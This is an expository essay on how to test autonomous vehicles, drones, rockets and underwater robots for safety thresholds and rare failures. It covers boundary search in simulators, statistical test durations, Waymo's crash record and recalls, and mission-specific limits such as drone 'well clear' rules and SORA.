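Software that learns from data is a harder test because nobody wrote the rule that determines its behaviour. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) searched for boundaries in Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car from camera images. They kept the track and weather fixed and varied the car's starting position, speed and direction. Their program, GENBO, starts from two similar states in which the car stays in its lane, makes both gradually harder, and then uses binary search to find a pair in which the car succeeds from only one state. Binary search repeatedly tests the middle of a sequence and discards the half that can't contain the change.

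The two states in a pair differ by no more than 0.4 metres in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in direction. In one pair, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left the road when it started at about 27 km/h. GENBO found an average of 10.7 pairs for the least trained version of the network and 5.9 for the most trained. Even an autopilot with full knowledge of the track had a few pairs.

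Biagiola and Tonella call these pairs "inherently flaky" because small timing differences in the simulator can change the result. They therefore repeated each pair three times and kept it if the two states gave opposite results at least twice. This removes some accidental pairs, but not all. If both states had an even chance of success, they would give opposite results half the time and pass the check half the time, even though neither state was safer than the other. The researchers then repeated each pair ten more times to measure how often it held up, but counted it as a likely boundary if it did so even once.

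After the researchers added examples from the difficult side of the pairs to the network's training data, the most trained version's average success rate on other tracks rose from 19 to 33 per cent. Looking for boundaries was therefore useful, whether or not they are sharp. But retraining, like any software update, changes what the network can do, so the earlier test results are out of date.

Newer work suggests that some driving systems have boundaries clear enough to trace. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026) describes a program that adapts a technique image software uses to outline shapes. The program finds two neighbouring scenarios, one with a collision and one without, then follows the edge of the collision region. It can start its search along the boundary of a reference driver model. In 35 test spaces with two varied conditions each, the program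 traced the boundary of Autoware, an open-source driving system, as accurately as a search of the full grid while sampling less than 11 per cent of the scenarios.

This is the strongest recent evidence for boundaries that testers can find, but it covers only two conditions at a time and two kinds of scenario. With two conditions, the edge of a region is a curve that a program can trace. With five, it is a four-dimensional surface with far more places to check. Agreement with a full grid shows that the program found the grid's boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary would stay in the same place if the simulations were noisier.

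*ScenePilot* (2026) generates encounters near boundaries to expose situations that a driving policy handles badly. A rough boundary is good enough for this, since a test that lands a little to one side can still reveal a weakness. A boundary written into a regulation would need to be much more accurate.

### From simulation to open water

A boundary found in a simulator is useful for setting limits only if the real vehicle has a similar one. In November 2017, a team from Johns Hopkins University tested this with a small underwater vehicle at a naval test range in Keyport, Washington. Mullins reports that they varied 13 conditions in simulation, including the start time, the battery charge and the positions of no-go areas, and obtained about 123,000 valid runs. From these they chose five boundary pairs, each showing a different change in behaviour. They could make only 24 runs in the water.

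Before the trial, the team simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original search, which had also missed other boundaries nearby. Around one pair, a very small change in the length of the transmission window raised the number of survey areas the vehicle completed from one to three. The team therefore prepared modified versions of the most sensitive scenarios, with the two halves of each pair further apart.

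In the water, the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation, and the tide tables had almost no relationship to the actual currents. The results for the five pairs were mixed:

| Change in behaviour | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Collides with a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandons a waypoint | Changed as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
| Cuts the survey short to transmit data | Both runs fell on the same side until the team adjusted the time window |
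| Returns to finish the survey after transmitting | Both runs fell on the same side until the team reduced the battery charge |
| Transmits before surveying | Matched in a single trial of the pair, before bad weather stopped the tests |

Mullins concludes that the real boundaries existed but had all shifted in a similar way. The evidence that they existed is reasonably good, because every predicted change in behaviour eventually appeared. It is less certain that they all shifted in a similar way. Adjusting a scenario until the expected change appears is weaker evidence than predicting where it will happen, and five pairs are too few to show whether a boundary in 13 dimensions has moved as a whole or changed shape.

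The trial also did not test whether the vehicle could detect real objects. The team couldn't put large obstacles in the water and the vehicle had no suitable sonar, so a simulated sensor fed imaginary obstacles to its software. A system that relies on cameras in glare or sonar in murky water might differ more from its simulation.

### What would settle the question

Testers could measure how wide a boundary is by repeating the same test many times at several points across it. Suppose a delivery drone lands safely in 99 per cent of trials in an 18-knot wind but in only 50 per cent at 20 knots. If the operator's wind gauge may be wrong by 3 knots, the gauge's error matters more than the width of the boundary, and a fixed limit of 15 knots would be sensible. If the success rate instead falls gradually from 99 per cent at 8 knots to 50 per cent at 25, there is no sharp boundary at any wind speed.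 The operator would have to decide how many failed landings are acceptable before choosing a limit.

A wide band could also come from something the testers didn't measure. Perhaps the drone lands well in a steady 20-knot wind but badly in gusts. Recording gusts separately might then split the wide band into two narrow ones, and the testers could check whether gusts were the cause by repeating the trials with the same gusts. If the outcomes still varied as much as before, the testers would have to look for another cause or accept that the drone's behaviour is partly random under those conditions.

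To check the simulator, the testers would have to predict the success rate at each point before flying, then repeat the flights without changing the software. If the real boundary was always 3 knots lower than predicted, they could correct the simulator with a few more flights. If it was 3 knots lower in dry weather and 8 knots lower in rain, a single correction would not be enough, and they would need real flights in each kind of weather before relying on the simulated limit.

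## Whether testing can show that a rare-failure target is met

A target for rare failures is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. Ten repeated flights can show that a drone often fails to land in a 20-knot wind, but not that it kills someone less than once in 10 million hours. Even a drone a thousand times worse would almost certainly get through ten flights without killing anyone.

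### Rules and rates

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes a framework for approving automated cars that uses two types of scoring rule. A prescriptive rule must always hold. For example, a car must never crash when all other road users behave reasonably. A single breach during testing fails the whole system, because it reveals a design flaw.

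A risk-based rule covers outcomes that must not happen too often, such as collisions caused by someone else's recklessness. Even a good car will sometimes crash when another driver runs a red light, so the outcome of a single test doesn't show whether the car is good. Each test therefore produces only a severity level, and the verdict depends on how often each level occurs over many tests.

For each severity level, the regulator sets the highest tolerable rate of events at that level or worse. If the limit covered only events at that exact level, a car about to fail for leaving small gaps could improve its score by colliding instead.

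Testers then convert the hourly rate into a share of tests. If $\lambda$ is the highest tolerable rate of bad outcomes per hour and a scenario occurs $e$ times per hour, the tolerable share of bad outcomes in that scenario is $\lambda/e$. With a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour, a scenario that occurs once an hour may end badly once in 10 million tests. One that occurs once every thousand hours may end badly once in 10,000 tests, which is much easier to check if testers can stage it. The variations of a scenario that testers choose must also be as common in the tests as they are on the road.

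Myers and Saigol give an example in which the limit is one severe outcome per 10 million tests and the car is tested in 10 million simulated runs. A result of no severe outcomes wouldn't show that the car meets the limit, because a car exactly at the limit would have none 37 per cent of the time. Two severe outcomes wouldn't show that it exceeds the limit, because a car at the limit would have two or more 26 per cent of the time. Myers and Saigol conclude that any number from 0 to 2 doesn't show whether the car meets the limit. Three is also inconclusive at the usual 5 per cent level, because a car at the limit would have three or more 8 per cent of the time.

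The verdict in such cases depends on whether the authority assumes that the car is safe or unsafe until the tests show otherwise. A car with no severe outcomes fails if it is assumed to be unsafe, while a car with three severe outcomes passes if it is assumed to be safe.

### Thirty million hours

Suppose that failures happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence chooses $T$ so that a system with rate $r$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

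$$e^{-rT} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Testing whether a system meets a target of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour would take 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years.

If the test allows one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none, so the condition becomes $e^{-rT}(1 + rT) = 0.05$. The solution is $rT = 4.74$, which makes $T$ about 47 million hours.

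The confidence level is also a choice. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 sets no minimum and uses 67 per cent in its worked example. At that level, 11 million hours of testing would be enough, but a system exactly at the limit would pass a third of the time. At 99 per cent, the test would take 46 million hours.

### Passing a bad system and failing a good one

A test can pass a system that misses the target or fail one that meets it. The calculation above limits only the chance of the first error. A system with half the permitted failure rate would still have at least one failure, and so fail the 30-million-hour test, 78 per cent of the time. Even a system ten times safer than required would fail 26 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system would have to be almost 60 times safer than required.

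Allowing more failures makes the test fairer to good systems, but also longer:

| Failures allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a system with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 22% |
| 1 | 47 million | 31% |
| 2 | 63 million | 39% |
| 5 | 105 million | 57% |
| 10 | 170 million | 77% |

All these tests pass a system exactly at the limit 5 per cent of the time.

The tester must choose a row before the test begins. Suppose a manufacturer plans for no failures, has one, and then asks to continue to 47 million hours under the rule for one failure. A system exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Depending on how severe the failure could have been, the manufacturer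 must modify the system, and then start a new test.

### What rain does to the calculation

These figures are for an average over all conditions. Suppose that a fleet does 2 per cent of its driving in heavy rain, and the authority wants evidence that the cars meet the same target in heavy rain alone. The cars would need to drive 30 million hours in heavy rain, which would take 1.5 billion hours of driving in all conditions. The thousand cars would need about 170 years.

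An authority that checks only the average could approve a car that is dangerous in rain. Suppose the failure rate is $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour in the dry and $20 \times 10^{-7}$ in heavy rain. The average is

$$0.98 \times 0.5 \times 10^{-7} + 0.02 \times 20 \times 10^{-7} = 0.89 \times 10^{-7},$$

which meets the target even though the rate in rain is 20 times the limit. Rain accounts for 45 per cent of the failures in 2 per cent of the time. In a slightly wetter year, with heavy rain in 2.6 per cent of the hours, the same car would miss the target.

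Showing that this car is bad in rain is much easier than showing that another car is good. In 30 million hours of ordinary driving, it spends 600,000 hours in heavy rain and fails there 1.2 times on average. A car that met the target in rain would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of failing two or more times in those hours, so two failures would be strong evidence of a problem. This holds only if the testers decided to look at rain before seeing the results. If they search hundreds of conditions afterward, they will probably find a few that look bad by chance.

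### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results at any time, and stop when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. In the version developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, the tester compares two possible failure rates: $r_0$, which is just bad enough to reject, and a lower rate $r_1$, which the manufacturer hopes to have achieved. After $k$ failures in $T$ hours, the record is

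$$L = \left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{k} e^{(r_0 - r_1)T}$$

times as likely under $r_1$ as under $r_0$. The system passes when $L$ is high enough and fails when it is low enough.

Suppose $r_0$ is $10^{-7}$ and $r_1$ is a quarter of that. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing a system with rate $r_0$ and a 10 per cent chance of failing one with rate $r_1$. Wald's rule is then to pass the system when $L$ reaches 18 and fail it when $L$ falls to about 0.1. With no failures, the system passes after 38.5 million hours, which is longer than in the fixed test. Each failure adds 18.5 million hours to the time needed to pass, but the manufacturer doesn't have to restart the test. A bad system can fail the test early, for instance if its second failure comes before 7 million hours.

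Sequential testing is therefore more useful for a system that has a few failures than for one that has none. It still assumes a constant failure rate, and the tester must choose the two rates correctly. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal that used the target as the good rate and compared it with a worse one. This shortens the test, but a system slightly worse than the target can then pass more often than the stated error rate.

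### Evidence from earlier systems

Bayesian statistics lets a tester count evidence from before the test. The tester expresses their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a prior, then updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, 95 per cent confidence still requires 30 million hours without a failure. Jeffreys' prior, another widely used option, gives more weight to rates near zero, and that difference alone reduces the requirement to about 19 million hours.

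A manufacturer could also argue that an earlier version of its car drove 20 million hours without a failure, so the new one needs only 10 million more. This assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is part of what the test is meant to check. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning such experience into a prior, and recommend treating every failure rate as equally likely until there is one.

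Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero after every software update. Developers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, as long as they have validated the replay and the hardware is the same. If they move a camera, the old recordings no longer match what it would record. Replay also works poorly when the new software's decisions would change what other people do. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the driver behind in the recording can't react to it.

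### Making rare failures less rare

Testers can learn more per hour by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Importance sampling tests these conditions more often than they normally occur, then corrects the result for the difference. In the rain example, testers could simulate half their hours in heavy rain instead of 2 per cent. A million simulated hours would then include 500,000 hours of rain instead of 20,000, enough to expect one rain failure. Each rain failure counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 of a failure, because the test contained 25 times as much rain as ordinary driving. Each dry failure counts as 0.98/0.5, or 1.96.

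Importance sampling assumes that the simulated car fails where the real one would, and that the testers know how common each condition is. If they assume heavy rain fills 2 per cent of the hours when it really fills 4 per cent, they will underestimate its contribution to the failure rate by half. With dozens of conditions, it is also hard to decide which ones to test more often. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of importance sampling in road tests, as opposed to simulations.

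Extreme value analysis uses near misses instead of crashes. Engineers record how close the car comes to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the closest approaches, and extrapolate to a distance of zero. In studies of ordinary driving data, this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than counting crashes would. However, the estimate depends heavily on how engineers measure closeness. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but less so for one that doesn't recognise a certain kind of obstacle, since it may have no near misses before its first crash.

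A third option is to split a rare failure into steps. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian only when one is present, so testers can separately estimate how often the car meets pedestrians and what share of them it misses, then multiply the two. If each estimate has 97.5 per cent confidence, the product has at least 95 per cent confidence. Both steps are quicker to measure than the failure itself, but the share missed on one set of roads or with one set of sensors may not apply to another.

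Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes crash data for its taxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported to the police.

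The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use a Poisson calculation and treat the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

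Even the low end of each interval is a large reduction, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in those places. The reduction was 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent for front-to-rear crashes, which include those where someone runs into the back of the Waymo.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group funded by insurers, examined an earlier period. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to a summary of the study by Webull, a financial platform, the crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was too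 small for a firm conclusion.

Neither study can establish a death rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes. If its cars averaged 20 miles per hour, which is a guess, 271.3 million miles would be about 13.6 million hours. Testing the EU's indicative rate of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would take more than twice that many hours, even if no one died.

The comparison also has gaps. Waymo can't fully match the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. It combines the miles from all its software versions, since dividing them would make each result less certain.

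### Stopped school buses

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo that November, mentions a letter from the Austin school district citing 19 such incidents.

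Waymo issued a recall in December because its cars, after stopping or slowing to stop for a school bus, sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 22 million miles in those 11 weeks. That is 8 per cent of the miles in Waymo's combined record, so a fault that caused extra crashes in that period might hardly change the total.

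Waymo had finished updating the cars on 17 November, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, in daylight on a dry road. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

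In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

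The filing shows that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but it doesn't show whether the update reduced it. A larger fleet or a longer period after the update could produce more incidents even if the rate per stopped bus fell. To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for water too deep to cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to narrow the conditions in which the cars could operate.

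With this kind of remedy, the company doesn't have to prove that the car is safe in floods, but the remedy works only if the company can predict where the floods will be. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

The next day Waymo also stopped using freeways in several cities because of problems in construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. In some, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

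The problem returned in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after three of them entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for not staying stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

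These failures are consistent with the good crash figures. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to an injury count, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 stopped buses a year and hits a child on one pass in 5,000. It would hit one child every 50 years on average, too rarely for crash statistics to reveal the risk in time. Under Myers and Saigol's framework, stopping for a school bus would be a prescriptive rule, so the first breach would have been enough for a fail. The regulator would still have to decide whether to take the cars off the road, which Myers and Saigol leave open.

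### What would settle the question

For some failures, a fleet could quickly collect enough data to show whether the target is met. The rule of three also applies per encounter. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a software version passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company needs about 3,000 correct stops in a row. A fleet of 3,000 cars could make that many stops in a week if each car met one stopped bus. The company would have to publish the number of stopped buses its cars met as well as the number of violations, separately for each version.

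Deaths are too rare to count directly, so the answer depends on whether forecasts based on near misses and simulations can be trusted. Researchers could test these methods on injuries, which are common enough to count. They would forecast the number of injury crashes in a fleet's next 50 million miles, publish the forecast, and later compare it with the actual number. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, they should see about 34 crashes, enough to expose a forecast that was wrong by half. Regulators would have a reason to give some weight to a forecast of deaths if the injury forecasts stayed accurate through several software updates, and in rain and darkness as well as overall. Frequent errors would leave little reason to trust the same methods for deaths.

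An authority could meanwhile approve a small fleet and decide in advance which results would end its operation. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe monitoring that continues through software updates and gives an early warning when a car responds differently from the system that passed the assessment. CERTAIN, a European research project that runs until 2028, is developing a method for such monitoring.

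## Whether a threshold can carry from one mission to another

If a company drove its taxis for 30 million hours to show that they met a target, the evidence would cover only the roads they drove on. If it then put the same software into lorries or used it in car parks, it would have to decide how much of the evidence still counted and whether the target was still right. People who set limits for aircraft, rockets, submarines and ships have faced the same problem, and have mostly set a new limit for each mission.

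### "Well clear" for large drones

US flight rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but leave the distance to their judgement. A drone has no pilot on board to make that judgement, so engineers needed a numerical definition. *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017) describes how one was chosen. A panel of US researchers coordinated studies by NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which compared candidate definitions partly by their collision risk. The panel recommended one to the FAA and to RTCA, a body that writes aviation standards. The two organisations agreed on a final version after adding their comments.

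Under this definition, a drone has lost well clear when three conditions hold at the same time:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet (137 metres) of each other vertically.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time until they are closest, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

If $r$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $c$ the speed at which it is shrinking and $D$ a fixed distance of 4,000 feet, modified tau is

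$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}$$

when $r$ is greater than $D$, and zero when it is not. For two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 300 knots, it falls to 35 seconds when they are about 18,600 feet apart. For a drone that is slowly catching up with another aircraft at 20 knots, it does so at about 4,600 feet. Simply dividing distance by closing speed would have allowed the second pair to come within 1,200 feet, where a sudden turn by either aircraft would leave very little time to react.

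The limits also had to suit the equipment in other aircraft. Many crewed aircraft carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision is imminent, and a drone that climbs at the same moment could increase the danger. Thipphavong and colleagues therefore used 1.3 million simulated encounters to test three definitions of a region in which the drone's system would restrict its vertical guidance. RTCA's committee accepted a region that begins when the aircraft are less than 50 seconds from their closest approach and are either less than 50 seconds from the same altitude or within 800 feet vertically. Those figures would need to be reassessed if the drone flew among aircraft with a different warning system.

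### The same drone near an airport

The large-drone limits worked badly near airports. In *A Comparison of Two Terminal Area Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Roberts and colleagues (2019) had earlier asked pilots to fly a simulated large drone into Sonoma County Airport in California. Aircraft waiting to land there fly parallel to the runway, and on one side they are only about 3,000 feet from it. A drone approaching the runway would therefore come within 4,000 feet of them in normal traffic. The pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to judge when they needed to manoeuvre, and they had more serious losses of separation than pilots in earlier studies away from airports.

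Monk and colleagues then compared two smaller definitions, both with limits of 1,500 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. One also had a time limit of 15 seconds. Sixteen drone pilots flew approaches with each.

| Result | No time limit | 15-second time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts calling for action against ordinary traffic | 46 | 113 |
| Well clear lost when an aircraft turned into the drone's path | 8 of 31 | 15 of 31 |
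| Losses with less than 15 seconds' warning | 1 of 8 | 8 of 15 |

Monk and colleagues preferred the version without a time limit. The difference in alerts is convincing because it depends mainly on where the other aircraft flew. The losses are weaker evidence. The researchers told the pilots about the 1,500-foot and 450-foot limits but did not explain the time limit, so some pilots may have broken a rule they did not know about.

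Monk and colleagues point out that a pilot who loses well clear under the smaller definition is in more danger than one who loses it under the larger. An operator with five losses a year near airports, where the smaller definition applies, could therefore have a worse safety record than one with ten elsewhere. The study did not determine when a drone approaching an airport should switch definitions.

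Aircraft without a transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's position, need yet another definition, since the drone has to find them with its own sensors. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four candidates. All use 450 feet vertically, but their other limits differ:

| Horizontal limit | Time limit | Chance of a near collision after losing well clear |
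|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6.9% |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% |
| 2,200 ft | None | 5% |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.7% |

The percentages apply if neither aircraft takes avoiding action. The second and third candidates have different limits but the same risk, so engineers could choose between them on other grounds, such as how far the drone's radar must reach or how often it raises an alert.

### Smaller drones

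For small drones, the same panel proposed 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the proposal was based on millions of simulations, did not cover the areas around airports and needed further validation. According to the *A2 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, researchers developed the criteria by working with the panel and simulating encounters between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The panel members' journal article is titled *Well-Clear Recommendation for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Based on Unmitigated Collision Risk* (Weinert, Campbell and colleagues, 2018). Unmitigated risk, meaning the risk when nobody takes avoiding action, is also the basis of NASA's percentages.

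Assuming that pilots and drones do not react to each other is a useful starting point, but in practice they do. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements* describes a later project set up to check the well-clear distances because nobody had yet assessed them as a whole against right-of-way rules, the limits of sensors and the behaviour of other pilots.

The distances may also be too strict in some places. Edmonds (2021), in *Demonstrating an Equivalent Level of Safety for sUAS in Shielded Environments*, objects that they are not reduced for drones flying close to a building or power line, where crewed aircraft do not go. A drone inspecting a pylon would have to avoid a helicopter 1,900 feet away even if the helicopter could not safely come any closer to the pylon.

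The definition of a near collision may need to change as well. It conventionally means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, distances chosen for crewed aircraft. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) derives an equivalent for smaller drones. A drone with a one-metre wingspan is harder to hit than an airliner, so encounters at the same distance can carry different collision risks. The 5 per cent in NASA's table would therefore represent a different collision risk for a small drone.

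### Drones over people

Separation limits protect people in other aircraft, but people on the ground need a different limit because a drone can fall on them even when no other aircraft are nearby. Many European operators assess both risks with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method published by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities.

SORA begins with a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In version 2.5, a drone up to 3 metres across and no faster than 35 m/s is in class 4 over countryside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, but in class 6 over a town with fewer than 5,000 per square kilometre. The operator can lower the class by making a crash less harmful, for example with a parachute. A separate air risk class, from a to d, depends on how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft.

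The two classes together determine which of six assurance levels a flight needs. In airspace with little traffic, the countryside flight needs level III and the town flight level V. At higher levels, the operator must meet stricter design, maintenance and training requirements and provide stronger evidence, including checks by independent assessors. In busy airspace of class d, both flights need level VI. If the ground risk class remains above 7, SORA no longer applies and the operator needs a certification process closer to that for crewed aircraft.

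The demands change in order to keep the risk roughly constant. SORA's target for people on the ground is about one death per million flight hours. If $\lambda$ is the number of crashes per hour, $\rho$ the number of people per square metre and $A$ the area in which a crash would kill someone, the expected number of deaths per hour is

$$R = \lambda\,\rho\,A.$$

For a hypothetical drone with an $A$ of 50 square metres, a crash over 50 people per square kilometre would kill 0.0025 people on average, so the drone could crash once in 2,500 hours and still meet the target. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it could crash only once in 250,000 hours. The operator's existing test results would still be valid there, but the operator would need about a hundred times as many test hours.

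### Rockets

The FAA limits the risk to the public from a rocket launch to one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. No individual member of the public may face a risk above one in a million per launch. Separate limits apply to people in aircraft and to workers at neighbouring launch sites. Many rockets now have an autonomous flight safety system, which tracks the rocket and destroys it if it strays beyond set limits, a fallback that nothing else on this list has.

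The calculation resembles SORA's. Suppose an established rocket has a 2 per cent chance of failing over an area where the debris would injure 0.004 people on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.00008, which is within the limit. For a new rocket with a 5 per cent chance of failing on the same route, the expected number would be 0.0002, which exceeds the limit, so it would need a route over fewer people.

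The current limit came partly from simplifying older ones. Until 2016 the FAA set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. It then replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards combined. A rocket whose only significant hazard was debris could therefore pose more than three times the risk previously allowed and still pass.

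The launch limit looks much more lenient than the EU's indicative rate for driverless vehicles, $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. If a rocket endangers people for ten minutes, one casualty per 10,000 launches is $6 \times 10^{-4}$ casualties per hour, or 6,000 times the EU figure. But 200 launches at the limit would cause 0.02 casualties a year, while the fleet of 10,000 driverless vehicles considered earlier would cause three or four deaths a year. Which system looks more dangerous therefore depends on whether the limits are compared per hour or per year.

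### Autosub3 under the ice

The loss of an uncrewed submarine beneath an ice shelf is mainly financial and scientific, so its owners can accept risks that would be intolerable for a taxi. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton accepted such risks for Autosub3, a 6.7-metre research submarine, before sending it under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica.

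The centre had too few losses to calculate a rate. It did have a list of faults from earlier missions in open water, so it asked outside experts how likely each fault would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in four environments. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, acknowledge that such assessments depend on subjective judgement as much as on hard statistics. The averages below follow from the eight experts' mean answers for 63 faults:

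| Environment | Average chance of loss after a fault | Range between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.2–7% |
| Coastal water | 3% | 0.3–10% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 2–28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7–39% |

The same faults were about 12 times as dangerous beneath an ice shelf as in open water, where a damaged vehicle can surface and wait for a ship. But the centre could not multiply every open-water figure by 12, because the difference varied from fault to fault. Its experts gave one later fault a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss in open water and a 67 per cent chance under an ice shelf. They judged two other faults to be a tenth as dangerous under an ice shelf as in open water.

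The experts also disagreed widely, so the researchers built an optimistic and a pessimistic model for each environment. They compared the results with the highest risk that the centre's director, who was responsible for the vehicle, would accept for each set of missions:

| Planned missions | Accepted risk of loss | Estimated risk | Monitoring distance then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
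| Minimum set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The director accepted more risk for the larger sets, which would produce more data. All four estimates exceeded the limits, so the team redesigned a faulty actuator and removed that mission's faults from the model. It also added a monitoring distance, which the vehicle had to travel under observation before going beneath the ice. The new estimates met the limits, but only on the assumption that the vehicle would complete ten short missions without a fault in a trial that had not yet taken place.

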